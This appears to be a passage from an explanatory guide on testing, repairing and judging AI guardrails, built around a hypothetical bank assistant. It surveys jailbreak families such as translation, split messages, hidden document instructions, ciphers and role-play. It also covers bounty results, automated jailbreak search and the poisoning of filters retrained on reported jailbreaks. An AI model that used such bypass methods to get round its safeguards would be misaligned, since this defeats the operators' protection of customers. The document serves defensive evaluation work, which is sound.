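Another tester succeeds against 90% of weak filters and 85% of strong ones. His failure lowers the chance only to 40%, because he nearly always breaks in and his failure was probably bad luck:

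0.1 / (0.1 + 0.15) = 0.4

Both testers have a success rate of 90% against weak filters, so that figure alone does not show how much evidence their failures provide. Kaur recommends estimating the rate against weak filters with a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. The bank could give its testers the real filter and a deliberately weakened copy without telling them which is which. If they cannot break the weakened copy, their failure to break the real filter is very little evidence that it is strong. The rate against strong filters is harder to estimate, because the bank would first need a filter it knows is strong.

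### Gaps in coverage

A coverage table shows what the bank tested, which a total such as "no misses in 300 tests" does not. The table below lists the forbidden results down the side and the variant families across the top. Each cell gives the number of clean tests and the upper bound on the miss rate, on the generous assumption that the tests are independent.

| Forbidden result | Paraphrase | Translation | Split over several messages | Instructions hidden in a document |
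|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses another customer's balance | 120 (2.5%) | 60 (4.9%) | 30 (9.5%) | 10 (26%) |
| Discloses another customer's address | 50 (5.8%) | 20 (14%) | Untested | Untested |
| Makes a payment from another customer's account | 10 (26%) | Untested | Untested | Untested |

There are 300 tests in total, so the overall bound is 1%. That bound applies only to this mix of tests, nearly three quarters of which are balance requests. For payments, which could do the most damage, the bank has only ten tests, all from one family. One clean test in each empty cell would still leave an upper bound of 95% for that cell, although the table would look complete, as it did with the design that covered every pair of values.

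Published research also leaves many combinations of attack and safeguard untested. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI systems that use tools, memory or other agents. They identified 284 attacks, 452 safeguards, and 660 pairs in which a source explicitly linked a safeguard to an attack. They rated a pair only if someone had tested that safeguard against that attack.

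| Rating | Meaning | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Little of the attack's success remains | 32 | 5% |
| Partial | A real reduction, with important gaps | 107 | 16% |
| Limited | Weak, indirect or easily broken protection | 139 | 21% |
| Not evaluated | No test of this safeguard against this attack | 382 | 58% |

One source tested a filter based on Llama Guard against malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description, and Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection as limited. For any of the 382 unevaluated pairs of safeguard and attack, a vendor could truthfully call the safeguard "relevant" to the attack, even though no reviewed source measured whether it worked.

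A safeguard may still work where it is marked "not evaluated", and the shares describe published research rather than deployed products. The review also covers more than guardrails, including restricted permissions and ways to clean up after an attack. The ratings required judgement, and the published agreement figures do not cover them. Before resolving their differences, the two coders agreed on 79% of the attack classes but on only 41% of the safeguards' points of enforcement. The count of 382 is therefore better evidence of a large gap than of the exact split between strong, partial and limited protection.

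### Families not yet seen

A coverage table contains only the families that testers have thought of. The Good–Turing estimate gives some idea of how much is missing. *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software testing. According to that paper, Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes. I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the bank has records of 200 bypasses and has sorted them into families. Thirty of the bypasses are the only ones in their family. The estimated chance that the next bypass belongs to a new family is:

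number of families seen exactly once / number of bypasses = 30 / 200 = 15%

This works because each of the 200 bypasses can be treated as if it were the next one to arrive, with the other 199 already known. For 30 of the 200, the family would be new, because no other bypass in the set belongs to it. About 15% of further bypasses should therefore come from new families.

The estimate is fairly rough with 200 cases. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.62/*n* for *n* independent cases, which means a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points for the bank. The estimate also depends on how the bank defines a family. If it counts the same trick in different languages as separate families, more families will have only one case and the estimate will rise. If one customer submits 40 versions of the same trick, the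 cases are not independent and the estimate will probably be too low.

The 15% is a share of bypasses, not of attacks, so it does not show how many attempts will succeed or how many new families exist. It also goes out of date once the bank makes a repair. For example, if the bank blocked every known family completely, all further bypasses would come from new ones.

The method can also be useful when testers have found no bypass. They sort everything the system does during the tests into kinds of behaviour, such as each route a request takes through the filter and the tools. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that, if no error has appeared, the chance that the next test exposes one is at most the chance that it produces a new kind of behaviour. Suppose the bank generates 5,000 random messages and sees ten kinds of behaviour exactly once each. The estimated upper bound is 10/5,000,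 or 0.2%, as long as a leak would count as a new kind of behaviour and the next message comes from the same generator.

### Attackers choose their own cases

These formulas all assume that future cases are drawn in the same way as the tested ones, but attackers choose theirs differently. The bound of 3/*n* applies to the population that the bank sampled, and the design effect corrects only for similarity within that sample. The formula for repeated attempts uses a success rate that an attacker can raise by learning from refusals. The Good–Turing estimate covers bypasses from the same sources as those already found, but a new group of attackers may prefer other families.

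According to Kaur, a clean result on one distribution places no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless something links the two. For example, the bank could get clean results on a million tests that include no uploaded documents, and an attacker who sends only documents could still succeed every time.

No one knows how closely public tests resemble real attacks. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, so this shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. It would be more important to compare them with real attack traffic, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of it. The hackers' logs that Talos analysed help a little, though they come from a different kind of attack.

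The bank can make its claim less dependent on the mix of attacks by reporting the highest bound for any cell in its coverage table instead of the bound for the whole test. That figure is 26% rather than 1%, but it applies to any mix of the combinations the bank tested. The bank has no bound for the combinations it did not test.

Even an accurate miss rate understates the risk once an attacker finds a gap. Suppose the filter misses one message in 10,000. A customer who finds that message by luck can send it again the next day with a different neighbour's name, and can tell other people about it, so their success rate could be close to 100%.

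## Repairing a guardrail and testing it again

The bank needs to repair its filter quickly after a bypass, but a hurried repair may stop only the reported message, turn away innocent customers, or weaken the filter against other attacks. When someone reports the message from the supposed daughter, the bank could take these steps:

1. **Reproduce the bypass.** The testers send the message several times, with the filter on and off, and record the filter's score, the tool calls and the answer. They also note the version and settings of each part.
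2. **Identify the forbidden result.** Here, another customer's data reached someone with no right to them. The testers check which parts should have prevented this, including the account lookup.
3. **Generate variants** from several families, and check that each one still asks for the same thing.
4. **Keep some families back.** The developers do not see the translations, for example, until the final test.
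5. **Repair the guardrail**, by retraining it, changing its instructions or tightening the rules for the lookup.
6. **Test the repair** on the held-out families, on benign counterparts and on the regression suite, a stored set of cases that the bank runs again on every new version.
7. **Release it in stages**, starting with a trial in which its verdicts have no effect.
8. **Watch live traffic**, and add each new bypass to the regression suite.

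The exploit still works during the repair and retesting, so as a stopgap the bank can block the reported wording with a fixed pattern or turn off balance lookups in the chat for a few days.

### Three repairs that pass a replay

Suppose the developers produce three candidate repairs, and each blocks the reported message. The results of the other tests might look like this:

| Test | Repair that memorises the message | Repair that blocks the topic | Repair that reopens an older gap |
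|---|---|---|---|
| Reported message | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Held-out translations flagged | 12% | 97% | 95% |
| Benign counterparts flagged | 3% | 64% | 4% |
| Regression suite flagged (98% before the repair) | 98% | 98% | 81% |

The memorising repair recognises little more than the original sentence, so it fails on the held-out translations. The repair that blocks the topic flags almost any message about a relative's account. It catches nearly every translation but fails on the benign counterparts, because it also turns away the daughter who asks about power of attorney. The remaining repair does well on both tests, but it no longer catches requests that a customer spreads over several messages. The bank had fixed that weakness months earlier, and only the regression suite tests for it.

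The bank should compare the old and new versions on each stored case, because the overall detection rate can hide new misses. If the new version catches 20 cases that the old one missed but misses 20 that the old one caught, the rate stays the same, even though some of the new misses may be more serious than the old ones.

### Training on generated variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole kind of jailbreak from a handful of examples. They used six jailbreak strategies, including ciphers and conversations that gradually lead up to a harmful request. For each strategy, a language model made up to 1,000 attempts to write variants that applied the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers then compared five ways of using the variants:

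- training a guard model, Llama Guard 2 8B, on them together with harmless requests
- having a language model write fixed text patterns that match them
- training a much simpler classifier on numerical representations of the texts
- showing the guard model the five most similar examples whenever it judges a request
- adding a protective instruction to the user's message

Each repair was tested on new attacks of the same form and on unfamiliar variants, such as requests in a different code. Training the guard model worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on attacks of the same form and 93.6% on unfamiliar variants. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that succeeded before the repair, about 4 of the same form and 64 unfamiliar ones would still succeed.

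Text patterns also worked well on familiar variants, cutting the attack success rate to less than a fifteenth of its original level after one example. They did considerably worse on unfamiliar variants, so they work better as a stopgap than as a lasting repair.

Generating more variants sharply reduced the success rate of attacks. Across familiar and unfamiliar attacks together, it fell from 12% when the guard model trained only on the observed examples to about 1.3% with the maximum number of generated variants. Peng and colleagues repeated the observed examples until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement must have come from variety rather than from the amount of training. This is good evidence that a guard model trained only on the reported message misses attacks it would catch if it also trained on variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less,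 and not consistently.

The unfamiliar variants still belonged to strategies that the filter had trained on, so the experiment does not show how the repaired filter would handle a new strategy. The bank's held-out families are meant to test that.

The test for false alarms was also fairly easy. The harmless requests were ordinary chatbot questions from a collection that had been screened for inappropriate content, and the filter had trained on requests from the same collection. The refusal rate rose only slightly, but these requests would reveal little about whether the filter had started to block harmless questions on sensitive topics. This could happen because some generated variants had lost their harmful intent. In one example, a request for a bomb had become a request for a device to warn the neighbours in an emergency. Training a filter on such a text as "harmful" teaches it to block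 harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues warn that rapid repairs may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do great damage. Such repairs suit the bank's balance lookups better than a tool that makes large payments, because the bank can fix the guardrail on lookups before much harm builds up.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker can corrupt a filter retrained with Rapid Response by supplying a small share of the reported jailbreaks. They say that Anthropic's safeguards use this method. Because of this risk, the bank should have people check reports and generated variants before training on them, and should run all its tests even when a repair looks routine.

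### A commercial guardrail with automated repairs

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in commercial use. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail built on a small language model. Since April 2026, an automated system has made most of the guardrail's updates. The system handles two kinds of gap: familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, and new kinds of harm in ordinary language.

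People still find the new jailbreak techniques, using customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Customers also report most new kinds of harm. To find others, the system looks for traffic unlike anything in the training data. It represents each text as a list of numbers and calculates a novelty score:

*s*(*x*) = average of 1 − cos(*x*, *x*′) over the ten most similar training texts *x*′

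The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a text with close matches in the training data scores near zero. The system keeps texts that score higher than 99% of the training texts and sorts them into groups. Once a group has at least 30 members, people decide whether it is a new threat. This may work for a company with many customers, but if an attacker sends the bank five unusual messages, the group would be too small for people to review.

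After someone confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, all the harmless examples are benign counterparts of the harmful ones. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the easier ones. It then trains a new guardrail from scratch on these examples and those kept from earlier updates. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.

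Ming and colleagues followed the guardrail through six updates, each for a different threat. The table shows F1 scores on test sets from real traffic. The last column gives the best score among eight static guard models, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3.

| Threat, in order of repair | Original version | Just before its own update | After all six updates | Best fixed guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
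| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| False claims about who owns a territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 78.4 |

Most of the improvement on each threat came from the update aimed at it. Five earlier updates together raised the score on disguised mathematics by about 11 points, and the update for disguised mathematics raised it by another 28. Repairing the guardrail against one threat helps with others, but not nearly enough to replace a specific repair for each.

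The comparison with fixed models is less informative because Sangfor's guardrail had trained on these threats and the others had not, at least not for this purpose. Scores on territorial claims were probably low because most guard models have no rule against them.

The test sets also have weaknesses. Ming and colleagues describe them as collections of the guardrail's own mistakes, which would put the original version at a disadvantage. This cannot be quite right for the role-play set, because the original version flagged 97% of its harmful cases. The set on dangerous advice is small, with only 128 harmful cases and 56 harmless ones. In two of the six rounds, the new version at first scored too low for release, so the system trained it further, and Ming and colleagues report the later, passing scores as their results. The test sets for those two rounds therefore helped decide when to stop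 training, which makes the results somewhat too favourable.

### Attacks from published research

For an independent check, Ming and colleagues assembled three more sets from published attacks that use classical Chinese, role-play or formal logic. These contain only harmful cases, so precision is always 100% and F1 is higher than the detection rate. With *P* = 1, the formula for F1 gives a detection rate of:

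*R* = F1 / (2 − F1)

| Published attack | Original version | After six updates | Best fixed guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 60% | 89% | 66% |
| Role-play | 70% | 94% | 96% |
| Formal logic | 56% | 86% | 84% |

The repairs also worked well on attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic. But the repaired guardrail beat static models by only two points on formal logic, and the smallest Qwen3Guard model did slightly better than it on role-play. The three sets also can't be used to measure false alarms.

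Ming and colleagues report false positive rates for only two of the six new threats. On role-play, where the problem was false positives, the repair cut the share of harmless requests flagged from 67% to 2% and hardly changed the detection rate. On gambling, detection rose from 43% to 99%, and the false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%.

The choice of training examples affected both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. When the researchers trained the repaired gambling filter only on examples that were difficult for the deployed version, it detected 90% of the harmful cases and flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. Training a filter only on its mistakes may therefore cause it to make different mistakes.

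Between April and June 2026, the system repaired 14 of the 15 new gaps that Sangfor identified. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and the attack was then passed to human staff. The system can process only a single request or a request with its answer, so it could not repair the bank's filter against requests spread over several messages.

### Losses on older attacks

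Training a model on new examples can make it worse at things it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites research showing that further training can quickly erode a model's safeguards, even when nobody intends it to.

Sangfor's system tries to prevent this by keeping examples of every earlier threat in the training data. It releases a new version only if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than 5 points. Once the system had been repaired for one of the six sets from real traffic, its score on that set never fell by more than about 1.5 points. The final version scored higher than the original on five of six public benchmarks and 0.2 points lower on the sixth.

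Losses were larger on the published attacks. Detection of the classical Chinese attacks reached 95% after the third update, fell to 87% after the fifth, and ended at 89%. Neither the fourth nor the fifth update lowered F1 by more than 3 points. The release rule compares each version only with the one before it, so small losses can add up without breaking the rule. The bank can avoid this by also comparing each new version with the best earlier one.

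An update can also weaken a filter against attacks that no update has addressed yet. After the update on territorial claims, detection of the formal logic attacks fell from 64% to 55%. The release rule would not have prevented this, because it covered only threats from earlier updates. A regression suite should therefore include every attack family that the filter catches even partly, as well as those that caused past incidents.

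Developers can update a guardrail without making it forget what it learned earlier. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that its developers updated for ten attacks in sequence without starting from scratch. On average, it blocked 98% of the attacks with shortened training and 100% with full training. But when Ming and colleagues tried the same method on the threats they studied, it never adapted to the territorial claims or the dangerous advice, because its detector responds to unusual-looking text and these messages looked ordinary.

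### Releasing a repair in stages

Some repairs do not require any training. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a system at Uber in which a guard model reads a list of what users may ask a particular assistant to do. To repair it, developers edit the list. This is faster than retraining, but a badly worded edit can do just as much damage, so each change goes through a fixed procedure:

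1. Developers copy the current policy and edit the copy. The version in use stays the same.
2. They test the new version on three pools of cases. The curated pool contains clear cases that every version must get right, the adversarial pool contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the production pool is a sample of live traffic. The new version has to meet set standards on all three.
3. A person reviews and approves the change.
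4. The new version runs in shadow mode, in which it judges a sample of live traffic but its verdicts have no effect.
5. It then takes effect for a limited part of the traffic, and later for all of it. If a problem appears, the operator goes back to the previous version.

When developers test whether to accept a change, they exclude the cases that prompted it, along with near-copies and variants from the same attack campaign. Pal and colleagues also limit the number of cases from each source so that a single attacker cannot dominate the production pool.

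This is sensible advice, but Pal and colleagues do not measure how well it works. They do not report how many faulty versions each stage stopped, or what standards a version had to meet. They say that the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests in production and allows fewer than 2% of the requests it should block, but they give no sample size or method for these figures.

What they did measure is the effect of editing the list. Their benchmark covers four invented assistants for office work, messaging, banking and travel. In one experiment, they divided it into three parts and tested each version of the list on a part that had played no role in writing it:

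| Version of the list | Forbidden or off-topic messages allowed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| After one revision | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| After two revisions | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The first revision fairly clearly helped. The second allowed about eight fewer bad messages out of roughly 330, which could be chance, especially because each version was tested on different messages. Testing all three versions on the same unseen messages would have been a better comparison.

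Another of their experiments shows how a plausible repair can block too much. Adding a list of forbidden requests to the revised list of permitted ones cut the share of bad messages allowed from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. A bank that adds a new prohibition after every incident could similarly make its assistant much less useful.

Suppose the bank runs its repaired filter in shadow mode on 100,000 requests. The new version flags 420 requests that the old one allowed, and allows 80 that the old one flagged. Employees read all 500 and find that 400 of the 420 newly flagged requests are harmless. At that rate, the repair would block another 4,000 legitimate requests in every million, so the bank might send it back to the developers.

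A disagreement between the two versions does not show which is right, and both can be wrong about the same request. Pal and colleagues therefore recommend that people also check a sample of the requests on which the guardrail and a stronger model agree. Unlike shadow mode, a limited release can show how people react to the new filter, because some blocked customers will reword their requests and some attackers will look for another way in.

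### Watching live traffic

A repaired filter can become less effective as attackers change their methods. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023 and arranged them by date. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts reduced the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on human labels, because most new jailbreaks differed only slightly from older ones. The method fails on a completely new attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then learns from that mistake. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, so the method might do worse against attackers who probe the bank's filter.

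To find new attacks, Piet and colleagues tried a different method, which tests what a suspicious prompt does. It separates the possible jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with other questions that the model should refuse, and checks whether the model now answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the detector missed. They suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the filter automatically. At the bank, an analyst who confirmed such an attack could use it as a new seed, and the testers would then repeat the process with its variants.

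## Deciding whether a guardrail can be trusted

The bank now has test results, a repaired filter and a plan for monitoring it, but it still has to decide whether to let customers use the assistant. "Is the filter safe?" is too vague a question to settle that, because the answer depends on who is attacking, how long they keep trying and what other protections are in place. A filter that stops a curious neighbour who tries for ten minutes may not stop a fraudster who tries for two days. The same filter may be good enough if the account lookup also checks who is asking, and much too weak otherwise.

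A claim the bank can test specifies the harm, the attacker, the effort and the other safeguards. For example, the bank could claim that, with the limit on lookups in place, a customer with no special skills who tries for two hours has less than a 1% chance of obtaining data about an account she neither holds nor has authority over.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) also begins with such a claim. It recommends five steps for developers:

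1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are meant to stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence from human testers, fixed datasets or automated attacks, and have outsiders produce or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
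5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The Institute's announcement gives no minimum detection rate or share of variants that a test must cover, so the developer has to decide what is enough.

### Four standards of adequacy

The bank could base its decision on any of four kinds of evidence.

| Standard | What a good result supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
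| Benchmark score | The filter recognises common harmful requests | Developers may have tuned the filter to the benchmark, which also omits the bank's own rule |
| Coverage of listed variants | The filter blocks the kinds of change on the list | Attackers can use a change that nobody listed |
| Effort that skilled testers need | Attackers with similar skills and tools will probably need similar effort | Real attackers may be better equipped, or may copy someone else's bypass |
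| Safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | The risk is acceptable if the premises are true | Precise figures may rest on guesses |

A benchmark score is mainly useful for ruling out poor filters. The other standards need more explanation.

### A list of known attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which is based on known attacks and defines those that a leading model should withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the standard as built entirely from defences that other developers already use.

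FAR.AI also tested four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques in different ways and ran 1,500 attacks against each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
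|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The same techniques worked far more often when an expert chose how to combine them. If each attack counts only once, 1.8% of the random attacks on Gemini were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones. A tester who tried only 50 random combinations would have had about a 40% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks.

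The $14,200 applies only to FAR.AI's own search. Someone with a technique that is not on the list might succeed for much less. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right, because a model that passes has withstood only published methods. If a model fails, anyone who reads the published research can get past its safeguards.

### The time that experts need

The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some have become much harder to find. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the second system as in the first. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives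 clearest picture yet* (2025).

This is good evidence that developers can make attacks harder, but it compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The government describes the rise as "between model generations", which sounds more general than the Institute's result. The Institute warns that protection varies greatly with the developer and the type of request. It also measured whether the models complied, but a model can comply with an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

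*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives a similar range, from about 30 minutes to about five hours, for the latest models from different providers. The speaker points out that developers have concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests. A model can therefore look robust in its developer's report and still produce offensive text when prompted in the right way.

Automation could again reduce the time needed to find a jailbreak. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours human testers need to break a guardrail may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would withstand an attacker who can automate the work.

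### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of long human testing. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is about guard models of that name, which are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for one.

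About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. (One report did seem to succeed completely, but only because a programming error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.)

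But the system that withstood all this testing was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version for chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, but the human testers never tried to break it. So in 2025, Anthropic's evidence for the system it could release was much weaker than its evidence for the original.

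*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) largely closed this gap. The researchers had people attack four systems using eight questions, and classed a bypass as "high-risk" if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
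|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads each answer with its request | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also uses the main model's internal signals | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of testing, testers found only one high-risk bypass of the final version, and finding it took 30 hours. This is much stronger evidence that the guardrail can be trusted than a benchmark score. The final version is also practical to use, since it refused only one request in 2,000.

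The ranking of the four systems is less certain. If the final version were no better than the first, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 bypasses in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the third, they would have found one or none 48% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which makes the differences look more reliable than they are. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

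Even a long test can mislead, as the third system's bounty programme shows. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bank that relied on the bounty alone would have wrongly concluded from the participants' failure that its attackers could not find one either.

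Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues require answers to all eight questions, while FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the requests. The one high-risk bypass of the final version got answers to six or seven questions. If it got seven, or 88%, it would count as universal under FAR.AI's definition.

### An example of a safety case

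Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends not only on the hours of testing but also on how many people will try to get past the guardrail and how much harm each can do. A safety case combines these factors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

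Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for an invented AI assistant. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount *T* to the expected harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument has three parts:

1. **Measuring effort.** Skilled testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given time. The system does not ban testers who behave suspiciously. Instead, the developer adds the time that a real attacker would need to get a new account, which a separate group of testers has measured.
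2. **Estimating harm.** The developer estimates how much time novices are willing to spend and how likely they are to succeed after that time, first without the assistant and then with it. The safeguards lengthen the time needed, so more novices give up. The difference between the two estimates is the harm that the assistant adds.
3. **Responding to change.** Testing continues after release. If the estimate rises towards *T*, the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before it gets there. The example allows one month for this, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

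The last part also requires a worst-case estimate, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working and the developer needs the whole month to respond. This deals with a weakness of the other standards, which describe the guardrail only as it was on the day of the test.

Clymer and colleagues leave the value of *T* open. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) explains that thresholds would let developers base release decisions openly on test results, but it sets none. The Institute expects some developers to need stricter thresholds than others. So neither the Institute's principles nor the example safety case contains a number the bank could adopt.

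A safety case also depends on many premises. The outline by Clymer and colleagues rests on eleven claims that it does not break down further, including that the test requests are representative and that the testers are more competent than the attackers. If the developer were 95% sure of each claim, and the claims were independent, the chance that all eleven were true would be only 57%. If one were false, the developer could no longer rely on the estimate, though the assistant would not necessarily be dangerous. Some inputs, such as how long a novice will persist, come partly from surveys of experts, so the final figure can look much more exact than the opinions behind it.

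Still, of the four standards, only a safety case connects test results to a decision. It also requires the developer to write down assumptions that a benchmark score does not show, so a critic can challenge each one.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that it is impossible to build a guardrail that nobody can bypass. Vassilev works at NIST and published an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

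The argument adapts a result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that no fixed set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of these prompts, and the forbidden set is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text.

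The guardrail is a checker *C*. Given a statement *T* and a possible proof *p*, it returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof that it can verify. The theorem is that, for every checker, some true statement exists for which no *p* makes *C*(*T*, *p*) equal 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a number *n*, and let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
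2. Suppose the checker could verify *T* for at least one of them. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of *T*.
3. Apart from the number *n*, this program has a fixed length, and writing *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits, far fewer than *n*.
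4. A program shorter than *n* bits has now output a prompt that, according to *T*, no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify *T* for any forbidden prompt.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem alone. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that blocks everything would catch every harmful prompt, even though the theorem applies to it too. To rule out a perfect filter, the argument would also have to require that harmless prompts get through.

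*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that check the programs an AI agent wants to run. It proves that if some programs have a certain dangerous behaviour and others don't, no guardrail that follows an algorithm can block all the programs that have it and no others. A finite blacklist cannot even block all the dangerous ones. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones.

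Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, but it is less convincing. A list with the correct verdict on every possible prompt would be a perfect filter. Such a list is logically possible, though it would be too long for anyone to write.

The proof also fails for large filters, because the search program in step 2 has to contain the checker. A guard model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens, at four characters per token, has about 32 million bits, and a program that prints it is hardly any longer. The contradiction requires *n* to be above 128 billion, and *T* would then be false for every prompt of up to a million tokens.

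NIST concludes from the proof that operators cannot install a fixed set of guardrails and expect it to work forever. This advice is sound even if one doubts the proof, because the Institute's experts have broken every system they have tested.

Even if we accept the proof, it does not show how hard a bypass is to find. It derives a contradiction without producing a working prompt, and Vassilev stresses that it gives attackers no recipe. The conclusion is consistent with a filter that misses one harmful prompt in ten and with one that misses one in a trillion.

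### Making attacks too expensive

Vassilev doesn't believe a perfect guardrail is possible, so he proposes aiming for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Operators would keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

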